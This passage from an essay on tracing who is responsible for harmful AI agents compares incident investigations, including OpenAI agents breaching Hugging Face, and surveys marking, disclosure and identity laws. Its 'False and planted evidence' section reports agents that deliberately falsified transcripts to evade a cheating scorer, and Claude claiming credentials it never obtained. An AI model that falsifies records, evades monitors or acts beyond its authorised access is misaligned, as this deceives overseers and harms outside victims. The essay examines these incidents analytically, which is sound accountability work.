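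Anthropic also concluded, with high confidence, that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. That conclusion requires much more evidence than a match between a session and an account. The attackers had posed as employees of a security company doing defensive tests, so what they told Claude about themselves was worthless as evidence. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's public report for omitting technical details, such as internet addresses and file hashes, that other organisations could have compared with their own records.

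The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Main evidence | Who had it | Time taken | What it identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Shared credentials, account and server name; agents' transcripts | Hugging Face and OpenAI | 7 days from containment to the link | Two models, individual runs and the responsible company |
| matplotlib | Public activity record; anonymous confession | The public; the operator | About a week until the confession | Agent software and GitHub account, but no named operator |
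| Philadelphia | Anthropic's review of its agents' actions; the tip | Anthropic; the police | About two months | Model and responsible company |
| Espionage | Claude Code activity | Anthropic | About ten days of investigation | Vendor accounts and, in Anthropic's judgment, a state-sponsored group |

In the three cases where investigators identified a responsible party, a vendor supplied the decisive evidence. In two of them, the vendor was investigating its own agents. Only the espionage case involved identifying a vendor's customers, and Anthropic did not name an individual.

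### False and planted evidence

Agents can mislead investigators without anyone intending it. SANS, a security training organisation, describes how Hugging Face's responders had to work through events mixed with the agents' monologues. Scattered test code looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which is a sensible way to recover but doesn't help identify the attacker.

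In the espionage case, Anthropic similarly found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for security managers, lists invented log entries among the signs of an AI attacker. Such entries may help investigators recognize that an attacker is an AI, but they don't show whose AI it is.

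Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately falsified their transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check the transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter them. METR found that more than 7 percent of about 1,300 transcripts contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples were small tests and easy to spot. METR's search missed some cases that the investigators found by other means, so the true share is probably higher.

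OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had provided, so the two accounts may refer to different records. Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

A vendor's transcript is weaker evidence if the agent controls the computer that runs its commands, because the transcript can accurately record a reply that misdescribes what the computer did. The victim's logs are a useful check, since an agent that falsifies its own transcript doesn't automatically change records on someone else's servers.

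There is no public evidence that anyone tried to frame someone else in these four cases. Human attackers did so in a well-documented case from 2018. The malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a hidden header copied from the tools of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the header did not fit the program it was attached to. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

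Someone could plant evidence against an AI company in a similar way. The evidence Hugging Face reported to OpenAI was not conclusive by itself, because anyone can leave a server name behind, and the login for the Organization 1 account had been public. OpenAI's transcripts made a frame-up very unlikely, but a framed company would have no such transcripts. It could only deny involvement, which outsiders would find hard to verify.

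A mistake in attribution could have serious consequences. Schneier suggests that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### Checking a vendor's account

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged readers to treat the announcement as marketing until someone corroborated it, arguing that a story about a model escaping and hacking a partner conveniently advertises the model's capabilities. But the admission could also hurt OpenAI, and Schneier soon asked why prosecutors were not charging the company.

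Better evidence came later. Hugging Face's timeline linked the intruder's recovered logs to submissions for an evaluation, which fits OpenAI's explanation. The timeline is not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to it, but it draws on records from Hugging Face's own systems. METR also found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

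METR's investigation came closest to an outside audit. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through an improvised message board. To check whether OpenAI had left out anything important, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

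That is a good test, but it depends on the message records being complete. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the system that they could feasibly have altered messages. METR considers significant tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.

The investigators also worked within limits that OpenAI had agreed with them:

- OpenAI set the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report.
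- Confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was outside their remit.
- They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes the removal. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

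A fuller inquiry would need more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

Outsiders can be confident that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because evidence from both companies agrees. They are less able to check how much each model contributed, because that depends on transcripts from OpenAI. They are even less able to check whether there were other victims, because only OpenAI could search its records for them. According to Forlini, OpenAI said in late July that its agents had broken into four accounts at four services, and that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

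The espionage case is harder to check because Anthropic was accusing someone else. A company may suffer less for wrongly blaming a foreign government than for wrongly blaming itself. Anthropic's records can support a claim that certain accounts attacked certain targets, and the targets can confirm this. Linking the attacks to a government requires separate evidence, and very little of it was public.

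A vendor's denial is also hard to test. If Hugging Face had asked every major vendor on 16 July to search for the intruder, OpenAI might honestly have answered that it knew of no connection, because it had not yet recognised its own agents' role. An outsider could not have told whether that answer was honest, based on a careless search, or a lie.

### How far ordinary investigation scales

AI is making it much faster to analyse evidence. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the intruder's actions in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't tell a defender examining an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving its systems.

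Thorough investigation remains expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. It was studying why the agents behaved as they did, so finding out only whose agents they were should cost less. METR's AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Such errors could lead to a false accusation in an investigation meant to identify a culprit.

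Investigators can analyse an incident faster and still not know whom to ask. On 16 July, Hugging Face still had no vendor to contact, and the incident was linked to OpenAI only because OpenAI got in touch.

The effort put into attribution also depended on the victim's resources. Hugging Face had security staff, outside forensic specialists and the computers to run a large model. OpenAI brought in teams from across the company, along with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Shambaugh had a spreadsheet from a volunteer, public GitHub data and his spare time. If an agent harassed a thousand people, most of them would probably have even fewer resources to investigate it.

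Many small incidents may never lead to an investigation. The Philadelphia police received a message that looked like spam, and they learned its source only because Anthropic eventually checked what its own agents had been doing.

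## Legal duties to mark and identify, and their cost to privacy

When investigators identified who was responsible for an agent, they relied on records that a company happened to have and chose to share. A government can compel some of this cooperation by requiring vendors to mark their models' output, punishing people who remove the marks, or requiring anyone who runs an agent to register it. Copyright law has punished the removal of comparable marks for almost three decades.

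### What copyright law achieved

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 added two relevant rules to US law. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass technical protection that controls access to copyrighted works, or to sell tools designed for this. Section 1202 forbids people to remove copyright information, such as an author's name, if they know or should know that this will help or conceal infringement. Breaking either rule wilfully and for profit carries up to five years in prison for a first offence.

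The law worked best against businesses, and it kept DVD-copying tools out of American shops. 321 Studios, which sold such software, closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop. But the court order against publishing DeCSS didn't keep it off foreign websites, where people who looked for it could still find it.

The law also burdened people who weren't pirates. In 2001 the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he gave a conference talk in Las Vegas on weaknesses in e-book protection. A jury acquitted his employer the following year. The printer company Lexmark used the law to sue a firm whose chips let rival toner cartridges work in its printers, and lost on appeal in 2004.

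Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions that allow some people to circumvent protection, for example blind people who need software to read e-books aloud. The exemptions don't allow anyone to sell these people the tools, so they may have no way to use their exemption.

Neither rule does much to protect an AI watermark. A watermark doesn't control access to anything, and someone who removes one to hide an agent's role usually isn't concealing copyright infringement. Section 1202 also excludes personal information about the user of a work, so it wouldn't cover a mark that identified a vendor's customer.

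### Duties to mark AI output

The EU, California and China have written separate rules for AI. The table summarises them.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Article 50 of the AI Act | AI Transparency Act | Measures on labelling AI-generated content |
| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, under a 2025 amendment | 1 September 2025 |
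| Who has to mark | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users | Online services that generate content for the public |
| Required strength | Robust as far as is technically feasible | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible | A label in the file's metadata; watermarks encouraged |
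| Is removing a mark an offence? | Not under Article 50 | Not for ordinary users | The measures ban malicious removal and forgery, and tools for either |

The EU's later start date for older systems comes from Regulation 2026/1744, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation changed only the paragraph on codes of practice in Article 50 itself. If the European Commission finds a code inadequate, it can impose common rules instead.

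The European Commission published the current code in June 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the code is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories have to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, as Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems.

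Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code's robustness standard requires marks to keep working after cropping, recompression, paraphrasing and deliberate attempts at removal. OpenAI's text watermark usually fails once a quarter of the words are replaced, so a company could probably meet the standard for text only if regulators read "technically feasible" generously.

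Signatories must also forbid customers to remove marks, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. They do this through their acceptable use policies, so a customer who removes a mark may lose their account but doesn't commit an offence under Article 50. Only China's measures target removal tools, as US copyright law does. Banning these tools could deter researchers from testing whether marks work, as the record industry's threats deterred Felten's team, though the word "malicious" in China's measures should leave researchers some room.

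### What the marks have to reveal

A mark can satisfy Article 50 without identifying anyone, because it only has to show that AI generated or altered the content. California also requires the hidden mark to give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers there must offer the public a free detector, but it may not reveal personal information found in the content.

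China's metadata label must include the provider's name or code and a number for the content. A provider that stored these numbers with its account records could identify the customer. A provider may give users output without a visible label if they ask for it, but it must make them responsible for labelling and keep, for at least six months, records of who received the content. These records may be more useful for tracing an agent than the label, which anyone can delete from the file.

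EU regulators can also order companies to keep records. Regulation 2026/1744 puts the Commission's AI Office in charge when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. The office can inspect the company's premises and order it to preserve data needed to check compliance. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a harassment victim couldn't rely on these powers to find an agent's operator.

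Lawmakers have tried to cover models that people download. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules but not from Article 50. Starting in January 2027, California will forbid websites that host AI models from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks. This may make such generators harder to find on large American sites, but it won't affect copies that people already have. A host also may not know that fine-tuning has erased a mark.

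### When an agent must disclose that it is AI

Marking rules cover content, so they don't apply when an agent clicks a button, places an order or runs a command. Other rules cover some of an agent's interactions with people. According to a summary by the business federation FEDIL, Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Since 2019, a California law has banned using a bot to mislead people about whether it is artificial in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote.

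These duties address detection rather than attribution, since a message that begins "I am an AI assistant" would satisfy them without identifying the operator. The AI Act also defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. An individual like MJ Rathbun's operator might therefore have no duty as a deployer.

None of these laws requires an agent to identify itself to a website's software. Amazon has tried to impose that duty through its own terms and US anti-hacking law.

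### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that Amazon's terms required AI agents to act transparently, and alleged that Perplexity had concealed the assistant's activity by presenting Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop the assistant from shopping on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The order never took effect because courts suspended it during the appeal, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports.

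The appeal turned on who had used Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. As Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains, the assistant works in three steps:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
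3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the assistant carries out in the browser.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. It held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", and that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

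The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The court relied on the fact that Comet ran on the user's own computer, so the result might be different for an agent that contacts websites directly from its vendor's servers.

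If the user is the one accessing the site, the decision might lead Amazon to try to hold the user responsible for what the agent does there. The court rejected Amazon's theory partly because it could expose people to criminal liability for using agents, but said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

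Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the ruling depends on that.

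Amazon had also just started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could not see people's passwords.

Amazon can therefore refuse entry to agents under its terms, but it has to recognise them first. No court in the case has ruled that agents have a general legal duty to identify themselves.

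### Thin identity and the A-corp

The Ninth Circuit could easily name a responsible person because Comet has one user at one computer, but other cases may be much less clear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and some agent in the group connects the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

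Arbel and colleagues argue that the law first needs "thin identity", a link from each AI action to a human principal. The principal may not be liable, but a court can't decide that until it knows who the principal is. Banks have to identify their customers for a similar reason, so that investigators can trace money laundering.

They also want "thick" identity, which distinguishes the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. They think this is necessary because agents will increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, so punishing humans won't always change what agents do, and punishing the wrong agent wouldn't change anything.

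Their remedy for both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AI agents would run but identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owners would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass limited permissions to others. Anyone harmed could trace the certificate to the A-corp and then to its owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

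The A-corp is meant to produce thick identity through self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would own both. Its managers would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt.

This second argument is much more speculative than the first. It depends on how future agents will behave, and a company can survive for a long time with quarrelling managers. Thin identity doesn't depend on this argument, since a registry could link agents to owners without letting agents run companies.

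The certificate would work best for actions that need legal recognition, such as taking out a loan. A lender could refuse any application without one. But an agent doesn't need a certificate to send threats or publish a false accusation. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. Even a mandate would help against harassment only if web hosts and vendors refused to serve agents without certificates.

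### Splitting the name from the agent

An A-corp's certificate is supposed to lead directly to its owners. The Chinese system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* instead tries to hide the owner from everyone the agent deals with, while letting the state find them after an incident. Its public launch was due in the third quarter of 2026. It divides the information between two government bodies:

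| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's verified identity | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | Which agents belong to a reference number | Whose number it is |
| A website or other business | That a verified person or organisation is behind the agent | Who that is |

The owner proves their identity once, then registers a public key for each agent. When a service requires accountability, the agent supplies a fresh signed proof with every call. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can compel the two bodies separately and combine their answers to get the owner's name, which neither body can determine alone.

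Staff of two state bodies that help run the system co-wrote the paper, but they are frank about the system's main weakness. The protection comes from keeping the organisations separate, not from mathematics, so a state that can compel both organisations can identify anyone. They argue that the separation at least means any request to identify someone is recorded in two places. That would help if a court or the public could inspect the records, but much less if only the government could.

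A cryptographic version could divide a secret key among several holders, so that a minimum number of them would have to cooperate to reveal a name. The paper notes that this has the same limit if every holder is in one country. Placing holders in different countries would make abuse harder but would also slow legitimate investigations.

The choice between these designs depends partly on whom the operator has more reason to fear. The Chinese system may work reasonably well for someone who mainly worries about companies profiling them, but not for a dissident who worries about the state.

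Companies may also be able to identify the owner. A service sees the same agent identifier every time, so it can link all the calls that carry a proof. If the agent orders even one parcel to its owner's home, the shop can probably attach a name to the whole history. Designers can reduce this linking by requiring proof once per session instead of with every call, or by not requiring it for minor actions, but both options leave more actions that nobody can trace.

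### The case against compulsory identification

Operators can have good reasons to stay anonymous. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that a person or small business may not want every platform their agent visits to know who they are, because companies have repeatedly exploited such information. An agent can also publish things its operator would be afraid to sign. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A US law that required a name on everything an agent publishes would probably face a similar challenge.

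From 2007, South Korean law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement in 2012, finding no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign websites. In 2011, hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites. A national register of agents and their owners would be a similarly attractive target for hackers.

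The split design addresses part of this objection, because a thief would have to break into two organisations to link agents to names. But it doesn't prevent a government from gradually expanding its reasons for unmasking people. A system built to catch fraudsters could later be used to identify someone whose agent collects evidence of official corruption.

Small developers could suffer even if nobody misused the data. A volunteer who publishes agent software can't hire people to handle certificates, registration and audits, as a large company can. Lawmakers can limit this burden. California's marking rules exempt generators with a million monthly users or fewer, and the EU code lets a company rely on marks that its model supplier adds. But Wilson Sonsini notes that many companies will need their suppliers' help to comply, which leaves them more dependent on large vendors.

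A duty to identify agents would also give big websites more power over their competitors. Amazon says its objections concern openness and security, and its complaint about stored login details is serious. But it also objects that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, which is a commercial objection. If every agent had to identify itself, Amazon could exclude the ones that cost it money as easily as the ones that threaten its customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Lawmakers could require disclosure while limiting the reasons for which a dominant site may refuse an agent.

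The most serious objection is that the people investigators most want to find will evade the duty. They can run an open-weight model themselves, register through a straw man or use a stolen identity. Only honest operators would then give up their privacy. Compulsory registration could even make false attribution more common, because a stolen registration would point convincingly to an innocent person.

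Supporters can reply that a law can be useful without catching everyone. Some harmful agents belong to people who aren't hiding. A legal duty also gives vendors, web hosts and payment companies a reason to check, and there are far fewer of them than operators. Copyright law was most effective against such businesses. The reply is convincing for agents that need a bank or a hosted model, but weak for those that need only a computer and an internet connection.

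It also supports narrower duties than registering every agent. A law could require identification only for agents that make payments or contact people, the cases where Chan and his co-authors thought identification most justified. For other agents, the law could require vendors to keep logs for a fixed period and disclose an account only under a court order. Websites would learn nothing about the operator, and small developers would not have to register anything. The logs would still be a privacy risk, but vendors already keep many of them.

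Agents that publish opinions or accusations are harder to regulate. MJ Rathbun's post harmed Shambaugh, but a law requiring every such post to name the agent's operator would also expose critics and whistleblowers who use agents to write. Allowing a court to unmask an operator after hearing both sides would protect these people better. The court could identify the operator only if the operator had registered or had used a vendor that still held the records.
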